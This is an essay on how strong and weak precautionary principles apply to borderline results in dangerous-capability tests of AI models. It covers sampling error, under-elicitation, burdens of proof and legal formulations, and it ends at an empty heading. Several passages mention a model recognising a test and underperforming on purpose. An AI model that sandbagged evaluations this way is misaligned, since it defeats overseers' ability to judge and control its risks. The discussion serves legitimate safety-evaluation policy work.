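# Strong and weak precautionary principles in decisions about dangerous AI capabilities

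## Borderline test results and the parts of a precautionary rule

A precautionary principle is a rule about how to act on a possible serious harm before the evidence for it is conclusive. Such principles developed in environmental and health regulation, partly out of dissatisfaction with past decisions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the chance of lung disease because nobody had proved the causal link, and by the time somebody had, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The principle has no single agreed wording, and philosophers often speak of precautionary principles in the plural. Two of the most quoted texts, the Rio Declaration of 1992 and the Wingspread statement of 1998, differ a good deal in strength.

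Before companies release their most advanced AI models, they test whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many of these companies have promised stronger safeguards once that ability passes a stated level. Sometimes the result is so close to the level that nobody can tell which side the model is on. One response is to treat the model as dangerous anyway, and a precautionary principle seems to justify this. But testing never removes all doubt, so if doubt alone were reason enough to hold a model back, a regulator could keep asking for more evidence forever. Whether any version of the principle can justify the caution without also justifying endless demands depends heavily on what the tests can establish.

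### Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer must give an AI model stronger safeguards or hold it back. By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies, nine of which included such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The most common thresholds cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

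Most of these thresholds are defined in words rather than numbers. In OpenAI's wording, as reproduced by METR, a model reaches the "High" level in biology when it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before a model at that level is released, and for a model at the "Critical" level above it, requires them during development as well. The lowest biological threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons of catastrophic potential.

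Limiting risk directly would be more principled. US aviation regulators do this when they cap the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) nonetheless recommends that AI companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because estimates of the risk from AI are still highly unreliable and capabilities are easier to measure.

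In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators give a model tasks that resemble steps towards the harm and count how many it completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses two such tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. One consists of 71 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The other is a single simulated attack with 32 steps.

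A threshold written in words does not set the pass mark on tests like these, so somebody has to choose one. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in any detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists this among its open questions.

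In a hypothetical case, a developer and a regulator have already agreed that a model crosses the threshold if it can solve at least 50% of all tasks of a certain dangerous kind. Evaluators cannot run every such task, so they draw a sample of 150. The model solves 66, or 44%.

### Why 44% does not settle the matter

A different 150 tasks would have given a somewhat different score. This is sampling error, and it is the easiest of the uncertainties to put a number on. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for the standard error, the typical distance between the score on a sample and the true score:

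standard error = √(0.44 × 0.56 / 150) ≈ 0.041

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction:

0.44 ± 1.96 × 0.041 ≈ 0.36 to 0.52

The result is borderline, meaning that this range includes values on both sides of the 0.50 capability threshold. Bowyer and colleagues warn that this textbook interval tends to be too narrow on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They prefer the Wilson interval, but for 66 out of 150 it also runs from about 36% to 52%.

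An interval of this sort does not give the probability that the model is above the threshold. To calculate that, an evaluator needs a prior, which specifies how likely each true score was before the test. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every score from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With 66 successes and 84 failures, the true score then has a Beta(67, 85) distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, with a mean of 67/152 ≈ 0.441 and a standard deviation of about 0.040. The threshold is (0.50 − 0.441) / 0.040 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability that the true score is above it is about 7%.

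On these figures the developer has a decent case, with odds of roughly 13 to 1 that the true score is below 50%. A longer test could strengthen it. If the model kept solving 44% of tasks, a test of about 265 tasks would bring the whole interval under the threshold. But expert-written tasks are expensive, and specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of items. Many published scores come with no interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

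A more serious doubt is whether 44% reflects everything the model can do. If evaluators give a model poor instructions, inadequate software tools or too small a computing budget, its score will understate its ability, a problem called under-elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an extreme case from an earlier generation of models. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. After other researchers built better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71%, or 100% with several attempts.

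Gaps that wide may be rare, but smaller ones turn up in current testing. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which covers models released up to April 2026, reports that models solved around 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). On two public tests of software work, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But on a set of medical conversations, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually make better use of a large budget than their predecessors, so a test with a fixed budget may understate ability by more as models advance.

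A test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task under one set of conditions might solve it under others. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no amount of testing can establish an upper bound within the current paradigm, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when elicitation is complete and because a model might recognise a test and underperform on purpose. Their argument is less restrictive for misuse by humans, where evaluators need only be better at eliciting the ability than the people who would misuse it. If a score has stopped rising over a wide range of budgets, that is some evidence of a ceiling, though it could also reflect the limits of the set-up. A score that is still rising at the largest budget tested is no evidence of a ceiling.

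If under-elicitation hid 5 percentage points in the invented case, the model's full ability would reach 50% if its true score under the test conditions was at least 45%. That score is (0.45 − 0.441) / 0.040 ≈ 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, and about 41% of the distribution lies above it. With the same 66 successes in 150 tasks, this one assumption about the quality of the testing raises the chance that the model is over the threshold from about 7% to about 41%.

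Five points is a plausible guess. If the 8% that AISI found on its own tasks carried over, it would amount to 12 of the 150 tasks, and 12 more successes would have raised the model's score to 52%. A longer test of the same kind would not help much. With 1,500 tasks and a score of 44%, the interval shrinks to about 2.5 points either way, but adding the 5 hidden points gives a range of 46.5% to 51.5%, which still falls on both sides of the line.

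Even a perfectly measured score on test tasks would not directly measure a model's ability to do harm. Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers want to know about, is often weak. Fewer than 10% of the tests that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Under-elicitation can only lower a score, but test tasks that poorly represent the real ones can make a model seem either more or less dangerous than it is.

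In biology, a model's test results can differ greatly from the real-world help they are meant to indicate. METR (2026) reports that o3, an OpenAI model of early 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to work either with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. They had eight weeks to work on laboratory tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group.

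That does not show that the models are safe. With so few completions, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI help could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, a weakness that has diminished in 2026 models. On computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI help did better than novices with only the internet, and in some cases better than experts.

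Anthropic (2026) calls the result a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But those tests do not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available before the results come in. In a similar case involving cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model "may meet" the company's Critical threshold.

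### Two ways to be wrong

Someone still has to decide whether to clear the model or hold it back. Treating a dangerous model as below the threshold is a false negative, and treating a harmless one as above it is a false positive. In the invented case, clearing the model carries a 7% chance of a false negative, and holding it back carries a 93% chance of a false positive. If testing understated the model's score by 5 points, those chances become about 40% and 60%.

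These percentages do not show which decision is better, because the two errors differ in how much harm they do and whom they harm. A false negative mostly harms the public, while a false positive mostly harms the developer and its customers. Research scientists usually guard more against false positives, because a false claim distorts later research that builds on it. Several philosophers discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argue that regulators should instead guard more against false negatives, because a mistaken belief that something is safe can be disastrous.

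Deciding against the developer means treating a model with a borderline result as if it had crossed the threshold. In practice that can mean quite different things:

- Added safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers, or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model, with which a thief could run it).
- Restricted access, for example release of the riskier functions to vetted users only.
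- Delay until the safeguards are ready. METR counted nine company policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development.
- Further testing, perhaps with a larger budget or more realistic tasks.
- A ban on releasing the model, or on developing it at all.

A false positive does little harm if it leads to two more weeks of testing, but a lot if it leads to a ban. But further testing may return another borderline result, which would be a reason to ask for still more testing.

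### Harm, trigger, remedy and burden of proof

Precautionary principles differ widely in wording, but philosophers have found much the same structure in most of them. Daniel Steel calls this structure a tripod. If a threat meets a harm condition, and what is known about it meets a knowledge condition, then a recommended precaution should follow. The economist Alan Randall has a version with adjustable thresholds, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out. If there is evidence stronger than some level E of a threat more serious than some level T, then a remedy more potent than some level R is warranted.

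In the case of the 150 tasks, the harm is the catastrophe the threshold is meant to prevent, and a score of 50% is only a marker for it. The trigger is the amount and kind of evidence of danger needed for the principle to apply (Steel's knowledge condition). Someone who wants to act on the 66 successes has to say whether a 7% chance is enough or whether it must be closer to 40%. They also have to say whether a suspicion of under-elicitation counts as evidence or needs support from a further test. The remedy is the action the principle then permits or requires, which can be any of those listed above.

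None of the three parts makes sense on its own. A 7% chance might justify another round of testing but fall far short of justifying a ban. In Randall's version, the more likely a remedy is to produce new evidence, the less evidence he requires before someone may use it.

A fourth part, the burden of proof, determines who must produce more evidence and who loses if the evidence does not settle the question. It overlaps with the trigger, but the trigger concerns the evidence already available. The burden comes with a standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence must be to meet it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a developer who carries the burden would have to prove safety only to a set standard, not with certainty, as critics sometimes assume.

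In the invented case, the outcome depends on that standard. If it is 95%, whoever carries the burden loses. A regulator would have to show that the model is above the threshold, but the probability of that is only 7%, or about 40% if the testing understated the result by 5 points. A developer would have to show that the model is below the threshold, and the corresponding probabilities are 93% and about 60%. If the standard is "more likely than not", the developer wins on either assumption, whichever side carries the burden.

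## Weak, moderate and strong formulations

The best-known precautionary texts set no standard of proof, and they differ on who bears the burden of proof and whether precaution is required. Lawyers and philosophers usually sort them by strength. A weak precautionary principle holds that uncertainty about a serious harm is not by itself a reason to forgo precautions. A strong precautionary principle holds that a possible serious harm requires precautions, often until the party creating the risk shows that the activity is safe. Some writers add a moderate category between the two.

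### From Vorsorge to Wingspread

The idea entered law in northern Europe around 1970. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 did not require authorities to show that an activity would do damage, according to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*. A risk that was not too remote was enough to justify protective measures or a ban.

Cousy (1996), in *The Precautionary Principle*, traces West Germany's *Vorsorgeprinzip*, named from a word for care taken in advance, to the federal government's first environmental programme, of 1971. In its 1976 environmental report, the government committed itself to protecting the foundations of nature and using them sparingly ("geschützt und schonend in Anspruch genommen"), as well as averting imminent dangers and repairing damage. The principle was at first a vague political maxim that meant something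 close to prevention. German lawyers gradually made it more precise by separating danger, where damage is probable and prevention applies, from the mere suspicion of danger, where precaution applies. On the figures in the invented case, the model that solved 66 of 150 tasks is a suspected danger.

The Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, now defines the principle much more fully. In its *Precautionary principle*, a plausible or serious indication of a risk to the environment triggers the principle. The remedy can range from a demand for information to a ban, but it must be proportionate, meaning that it must fit the size and likelihood of the harm and impose no more burden than necessary. The law can then make the party causing the risk responsible for refuting the indications.

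International versions of the precautionary principle vary in strength, with no steady trend over time. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong versions, collects many of these texts in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). In the World Charter for Nature of 1982, one of the earliest and strictest, the United Nations declared that where people do not fully understand the possible adverse effects of activities, "the activities should not proceed". In 1987, ministers discussing the North Sea accepted only that precaution "may require" controls on the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link.

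The most quoted wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle specifies how grave the threat must be, but not how much evidence for it is needed or who bears the burden of proof. Ahteensuu points out in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle in the Risk Management of Modern Biotechnology* that this commits anyone to very little, because it rules out uncertainty as a reason to postpone precautions without making it a reason to take them.

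Six years later, around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger formulation. They wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken even if some cause and ...". They added that the activity's proponent, not the public, should bear the burden of proof.

The Wingspread trigger is lower than Rio's, because the threat need not be serious or irreversible. Some precaution is mandatory and need not be cost-effective, although the signatories did not specify which precaution. Whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. Sunstein observes that everything depends on what that party must show, which the signatories left open. A less famous passage, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, requires an open and democratic process and an examination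 of the full range of alternatives, "including no action".

*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) places most legal texts between Rio and Wingspread. In these moderate formulations, possible severe and irreversible damage justifies precaution, but not every precaution regardless of its drawbacks. One of the paper's examples is the European Commission's communication of 2000. According to the OECD's summary, officials may invoke the principle only after a scientific evaluation, and they must weigh the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. Their measures must be proportional and must not aim at zero risk. They may also respond with a research project or decide not to act.

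The Commission also wanted officials to review their measures as the science improved, and to indicate who must produce the missing evidence. The reviews are attractive to a developer with a borderline result, because they would make a decision against the developer provisional. But the measures stay in force as long as the data are "incomplete, imprecise or inconclusive", and data on what an AI model can do may always be so.

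Some defenders of strong principles have moved towards the middle too. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that regulators should presume in favour of regulation when an activity poses serious threats, and that the activity's proponent should have to overcome this presumption. He restores the word "serious", which the Wingspread statement lacks, because he thinks bans and restrictions are too expensive for trivial dangers. The default regulation can be as mild as a warning label. To avoid it, a proponent might have to show that there is no substantial risk, or only that the benefits outweigh the risks. Sachs rejects versions that demand zero risk.

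### Stewart's four versions

The legal scholar Richard Stewart sorts precautionary principles mainly by what a regulator does. Sunstein reproduces his four versions, which in substance are these:

- Non-preclusion. Scientific uncertainty should not prevent regulators from acting on an activity that poses a risk of substantial harm.
- Margin of safety. Regulators should keep an activity some way below the level that appears to be harmless.
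- Best available technology. If an activity has an uncertain potential for substantial harm, regulators should require the best protective technology there is, unless those in favour of the activity show that it presents "no appreciable risk".
- Prohibitory. Regulators should forbid such an activity, unless those in favour of it show the same thing.

Rio is close to the non-preclusion version. The best-available-technology and prohibitory versions have the same trigger and put the same burden on the developer, so they differ only in the remedy. Sunstein concludes that the level of uncertainty and the choice of regulatory tool can vary separately, and that every tool has a corresponding precautionary principle. Under a disclosure principle, for example, the developer in the invented case would have to publish the 44% score and its interval, and could then release the model.

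In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002), Stewart argues against the stricter versions. He calls it conceptually unsound to require prohibitions or technology controls because of an uncertain risk, and he denies that uncertainty in itself justifies precaution. But he wants regulators to consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of getting more information before a risky activity goes ahead. The value of more information could support a delay in the 150-task case, but only for a test that might change the decision. If the main doubt is under-elicitation, that test would be a rerun with a much larger computing budget.

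### Arguments, actions and beliefs

The non-preclusion version differs from Stewart's other three in kind as well as in strength. It rules out the argument that regulators must not act because nobody has proved the harm, whereas the others select an action. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, illustrates the difference with a regulator who must choose a limit for arsenic in drinking water of 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. A principle that only rules out bad arguments does not determine which limit to choose, but it excludes methods of choosing that would leave the regulator unable to act whenever the science is uncertain.

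A precautionary principle can also govern what people believe, or at least what they accept as a basis for decisions. One proposal would give evidence of harm more weight than evidence of safety. John Harris and Søren Holm object that this would distort beliefs over time and could do more harm than good. Stephen John replies that regulators aim mainly to reduce harm, not to find the truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both positions.

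Per Sandin and colleagues make a less drastic proposal that avoids much of this dispute. Regulators would adopt precautionary defaults, cautious assumptions used in place of missing information until somebody obtains it. Toxicologists already do something similar. To set a limit for humans, they take a dose that animal experiments show to be acceptable and divide it, usually by 100, without having to assume that humans are exactly 100 times as sensitive as the animals.

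The 5 points of hidden ability in the invented case could work in the same way. An evaluator could add 5 points to every score without believing that testing always hides exactly 5, and could drop the correction for a developer whose elicitation was demonstrably thorough. This default would greatly affect the decision before anyone applied a rule about what to do.

### Whether the weak version is trivial

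Critics object to both weak and strong versions with an argument that Steel calls the dilemma objection. They say weak versions are true but trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking a precaution. Strong versions, they say, are irrational, because precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against every possible serious harm would often forbid the precaution it recommends.

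Sunstein calls the weak versions a "truism" and the strong version paralysing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catriona McKinnon gives a different reason for considering the weak versions trivial. If a principle merely permits precautions, a government can comply with it without ever taking any.

The usual reply is that people do demand certainty, and that "not proven" has often worked as a defence. Asbestos is the standard example. The OECD adds that the British government, in its early response to mad cow disease, mistook "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". Sunstein himself concedes much of this. He cites a survey in which nearly one-fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take any steps with economic costs until "we are sure that global warming is really a problem". He also notes that well-organised private groups exploit the wish for certainty,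 and says the work of countering it "should not be trivialized".

Steel adds that the weak version restricts the methods regulators may use. Cost-benefit analysis, for example, needs numerical probabilities. If nobody can supply them, a regulator who insists on that method will do nothing, so the weak version counts against using it. In the 150-task case, a number can be calculated, but changing one assumption about the testing moves it from 7% to 41%. The weak version would exclude a developer's argument that the regulator should wait until experts agree on a single figure.

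How much the weak version achieves depends on how good the developer's argument is. Suppose the regulator wants added safeguards, and the developer replies that nobody has proved the model to be over 50%. The weak version rules out that reply. It also rules out a request to postpone inexpensive safeguards until a longer test is finished. But the developer in the invented case has a better argument, that the odds are roughly 13 to 1 in its favour. This argument appeals to evidence, and the weak version does not rule it out. Nor does it rule out a complaint that the safeguards cost more than they are worth, since Rio covers only cost-effective measures.

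A weak principle also leaves the legal burden of proof unchanged. When Sachs wrote in 2011, the main US law on toxic chemicals required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove an "unreasonable risk" before restricting a chemical. Proving such a risk did not require certainty, so the law was arguably compatible with a weak precautionary principle. Sachs nonetheless thinks this burden had crippled chemical regulation.

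Some writers give the weak version slightly more content. The philosopher Neil Manson, whom Ahteensuu quotes, describes weaker versions as "burden-removing", meaning that regulators no longer have to meet the normal scientific standard and a reasonable suspicion is enough to justify regulation. On this reading, the regulator in the invented case has the authority to act on the 44% result if the suspicion of under-elicitation is reasonable, but it is not required to act.

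Sunstein suggests making the weak version more useful by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might support only further research, somewhat stronger evidence might support public disclosure, and regulatory controls would need stronger evidence still. A 7% chance of harm and a 41% chance could then lead to different remedies, although the weak version itself does not specify which remedy fits which probability.

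The weak version is also asymmetric in a way that matters for borderline results. It stops developers from using uncertainty to postpone precautions, but it does not stop regulators from using uncertainty to prolong them. A regulator could hold a model back and order one test after another indefinitely without violating Rio, as long as the delay remained cost-effective.

### More than one scale

The labels "weak" and "strong" suggest a single scale. Ahteensuu argues that there is no such scale, because writers use at least four different criteria to tell the two apart:

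- whether precaution needs scientific evidence of the hazard, or whether a conceivable disaster is enough
- who carries the burden of proof
- whether precaution is permitted or mandatory
- whether the costs and benefits of the precaution count

A principle can be strong on one criterion and weak on another. The principle Sachs defends makes some regulation the default and puts the burden of proof on the proponent, so it is strong on both of those criteria. But it also lets the proponent meet that burden by showing that benefits exceed costs, whereas critics usually complain that strong principles ignore costs. The Umweltbundesamt requires plausible indications of risk and a proportionate response, which both seem weak, yet it allows the burden of proof to shift.

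Even the standard examples are hard to place. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar list the Wingspread statement among strong formulations, in which the mere possibility of severe damage is sufficient grounds for precaution, however unlikely the damage and whatever the precaution costs. The signatories did not go that far, since they wrote about causal relationships that are not "fully" established, which seems to presuppose some evidence. Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar accept that strength has several dimensions, including how serious the harm must be and how forceful the measures are.

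Ahteensuu argues that if weak and strong are the two ends of a continuum, there are at least four such continua, with no agreement on which is the right one. He would prefer people to state the criterion they mean, and he thinks the labels add nothing once they have done so.

The philosopher Mariam Thalos goes further in *There is no core to precaution*, which criticises Stephen Gardiner's attempt to state a core precautionary principle of moderate strength. She draws on navigation, where people use different precautionary practices at different stages, from first confronting a dilemma to resolving it, and she sees no way to rank these practices by strength. The remedies for a borderline result are somewhat similar, since it is not obvious whether a further test or a filter is the stronger precaution. The test is useful while nobody knows which side of the threshold the model is on, and the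 filter is useful once the model has users.

Precautionary rules that differ in only one respect can still be ranked by strictness. If two rules have the same remedy, but one applies at a 7% chance of danger and the other only at 40%, the first is plainly more cautious. Stewart's prohibitory version is likewise stricter than his best-available-technology version, because only the remedy differs. Ranking becomes difficult when rules differ in more than one respect.

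For example, neither Stewart's margin-of-safety version nor his best-available-technology version is stronger in general. Suppose that a model over the threshold may not be released, and that the regulator wants a margin of 10 points, so a model must score below 40%. The margin-of-safety version then blocks the model that scored 44%, while the best-available-technology version allows its release with safeguards. But the margin-of-safety version allows the release of a model that scored 30% without requiring safeguards, while the best-available-technology version still requires them unless the developer can show that there is no appreciable risk.

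### The four versions applied to the 44% result

| Version | Decision on the model that solved 66 of 150 tasks | What more testing could change |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | The regulator may clear the model or decide against the developer. It may not clear the model merely because the danger is unproven. | Nothing that the rule itself requires |
| Margin of safety | The model needs a gap below 50%. It passes a 5-point margin on its score alone, but fails if the margin is 10 points or if the whole 95% interval must clear the margin. | It could settle the matter, unless the model's ability is close to the new, lower line |
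| Best available technology | The developer may release the model with the best safeguards that exist. | It could free the developer from the safeguards |
| Prohibitory | The developer may not release the model until it shows that there is no appreciable risk. | It could lift the ban, if tests can establish safety at all |

Sunstein notes that a safety margin can be set small, to guard against likely risks, or large enough to guard against the worst case. With a margin of 5 points, the model must score below 45%. Its measured score of 44% is just low enough, but there is a 41% chance that its true score is above 45%, so a rule based only on the measured score would offer little protection.

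A more careful regulator would want the whole 95% interval to be below 45%. The model would meet that standard only if it had solved at most 55 of the 150 tasks. A longer test would help the developer little, because if the model kept solving 44% of tasks, the interval would fit under 45% only after about 9,500 tasks. The margin lowers the threshold from 50% to 45%, which makes the model's 44% borderline. Models that score well below 45% don't have this problem and can be cleared quickly.

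The best-available-technology version depends least on the test. The developer can release the model with safeguards before anyone establishes which side of the threshold it is on, so the regulator has little reason to keep asking for evidence. The developer does have a reason to produce some, because good evidence would free it from the safeguards. But the best safeguards available may still be poor. If the best filters stopped only half of all dangerous requests, the developer could release the model with them even if there were a 41% chance that it was over the threshold. If the model is harmless, its users put up with unnecessary filters.

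Under the prohibitory version, the decision depends on what counts as "appreciable". A 7% chance of being over the threshold sounds appreciable, especially next to the one-in-a-billion limit that aviation regulators use. The developer could object that this is not a 7% chance of catastrophe, since a model can be over the threshold without anyone using it to do great harm. The objection is fair, but to rely on it the developer would need to estimate the risk of catastrophe, and such estimates are still highly unreliable for AI. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, no amount of testing would meet the demand, and the ban would be permanent.

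Regulators can also combine several precautions without noticing their combined effect. Suppose a regulator adds 5 points to every score by default to allow for hidden ability, requires a 5-point margin below the threshold, and requires the whole 95% interval to be under the resulting line. Each step is defensible, though the first two may well respond to the same worry about under-elicitation. Together, the three steps lower the threshold in practice from the official 50% to 32%, so a model may solve no more than 48 of the 150 tasks.

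## How much evidence of danger is enough to act

A regulator that piles one margin on another ends up acting on very weak evidence of danger, without ever having decided how much evidence it wants. An explicit trigger would force that decision. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed triggers at almost every level. From lowest to highest, the main ones are:

- Mere possibility. Nobody can show that the harm will not happen.
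- Realistic possibility. There is some reason to think the harm could happen, even if nobody can put a reliable number on it.
- Minimum probability. The chance of harm is above a stated figure, such as one in a million.
- Credible scientific evidence. Studies or tests of ordinary scientific quality point to the harm without proving it.
- Likely harm. The harm is more probable than not.

The order is only approximate, since some of these triggers concern how probable the harm is and others how good the evidence is. In an example from *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle* (Carter and Peterson, 2014), somebody knows for certain that one activity has a 30% chance of wiping out a species of salmon, and has a weakly supported belief that another has an 80% chance of doing so. It is not obvious which activity deserves the stricter rule.

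For the 150 tasks, the question is how much evidence a regulator needs that the model is over the 50% threshold. The standards at the two ends of the list are easy to reject. If mere possibility were enough, no model would ever pass, because even one that solved 5 of the 150 tasks might have done better with other tools. Requiring likely harm is too strict. When harm is likely, German lawyers speak of danger and apply ordinary prevention, so a precautionary principle that waited until then would add nothing, and a model with a 41% chance of being over the threshold would not be restricted.

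### Realistic possibilities

Most defenders of precaution require that a threat at least be realistic. The philosopher Henry Shue has called this an "anti-paranoia requirement", and Stephen Gardiner builds a similar condition into his version of the principle. For example, the feared damage to health from 5G telephone networks is enormous, but the fears have no credible scientific basis, so the principle does not apply.

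It is harder to say what makes a possibility realistic. Many defenders reserve the principle for cases in which nobody can calculate probabilities, but if nobody knows anything about how probable a threat is, nobody has grounds to call it realistic. Defenders can avoid this problem by applying the principle where probabilities can be estimated only roughly, since any evidence that makes an outcome realistic also supports at least a rough estimate of its probability. Climate scientists might, for example, put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet is already unstable at between 1% and 18%. With a range that wide, a cost-benefit analysis can give a clear answer only by relying on a best guess that looks more exact than it is. Where the probabilities are well known, cost-benefit analysis works better and there is little need for a precautionary principle.

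Evidence that an outcome is more than merely possible can include a known mechanism, independent lines of evidence, agreement among experts, and precedents. Hidden ability in an AI model has a known mechanism, since a model with a larger budget can reason for longer and make more attempts. It also has precedents in AISI's cyber tasks and the GPT-4 Turbo result. It is therefore a realistic possibility that the model that scored 44% has 5 points of hidden ability.

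But suppose the developer reran the test with better tools, at ten and then a hundred times the original budget, and the model still solved 66 tasks. Hidden ability would remain possible, and a regulator would want some check that the model was not underperforming on purpose, but there would be much less reason to call hidden ability a realistic possibility. Further testing can therefore help a developer avoid triggering precautions if the rule requires a realistic possibility of danger, but not if a mere possibility is enough.

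The seriousness of the harm matters only after a threat has passed the minimum test for evidence. From then on, the worse the harm, the less further evidence a precaution needs. Without the minimum test, a sufficiently catastrophic scenario would justify any precaution, however weak the evidence for the scenario.

The best response also depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the data are early or scanty, more research is the natural response. If the uncertainty comes from the nature of the system, research will not remove it soon, and the money is better spent on other precautions. In the invented case, more research could reduce the sampling error, but it may not soon settle whether any test can draw out everything a model can do.

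### A minimum probability

A stated minimum probability looks more exact. Lawyers call such a limit *de minimis*, after the maxim that courts ignore trifles. The US Food and Drug Administration brought the idea into risk regulation in the 1980s for substances that could in principle cause cancer but were very unlikely to in the amounts people consumed. Carter and Peterson think it would be absurd to take precautions against, say, a 1-in-19-billion lifetime risk of cancer from a food additive.

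They argue, however, that a limit of this kind is not enough, because the estimate may be wrong. If someone puts the chance that a substance causes cancer at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that this figure is right, nobody should ignore the risk. A regulator therefore needs both a first-order probability, which is the chance of the harm, and a second-order probability, which is the chance that the first estimate is correct, but it is difficult to combine them.

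Multiplying the estimated probability of harm by the confidence in that estimate gives the wrong result. One in a billion times 1% is one in 100 billion, so the less anyone trusts the estimate, the safer a substance appears. Setting a separate limit for each creates arbitrary jumps. Suppose a regulator ignores risks below one in a billion if it is at least 95% sure of the estimate. It would ignore a risk just under one in a billion at 95% confidence, but would have to act on a risk of one in a trillion at 94.9%.

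One reply is that multiplying harm by probability works as long as the outcome is fixed. If two metres is the worst realistic sea-level rise this century, shaky evidence that the sea will rise that much is a reason for less precaution. Doubt seems to call for more precaution only when the outcome could be worse than forecast, as when the forecast is one metre but the rise could be two.

That reply helps with worst cases, but the 150 tasks suggest a simpler diagnosis, which is that multiplication leaves out what happens if the estimate is wrong. The chance that the model is over the threshold is about 7% if the test drew out its full ability. Suppose an evaluator gives that only even odds, and thinks that otherwise the test hid 5 points, which makes the chance 41%. Multiplying 7% by one half gives an absurdly reassuring 3.5%. The full calculation includes the other half:

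0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 41% = 24%

Doubt about a test result changes the estimated probability of danger, raising it if the result was reassuring and lowering it if the result was alarming. Calculating the new probability requires an estimate of how likely the danger is if the first estimate is wrong. Evaluators have some data on this for tests run with too small a budget. For a model that may be deliberately hiding its ability, they may have little more than a guess, and then they can't reliably calculate how much their doubt should change the probability.

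Carter and Peterson raise another difficulty. If worse harms need less evidence, the standard of evidence depends on who decides how serious a harm is. In 2012 the discovery of a spider believed extinct held up a $15 million road project in Texas for several weeks, and environmentalists and builders disagreed profoundly about how much the spider mattered. If the most worried party decides, the standard will nearly always be too low. If everyone's interests are averaged, the standard will be much the same for every harm. And a single standard for all harms gives catastrophes no special treatment.

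This is less of a problem for AI capability thresholds than for spiders, because developers usually write down before testing which harm a threshold is meant to guard against. They often describe that harm as catastrophic, which makes it hard to claim afterwards that little was at stake.

### Probability neglect

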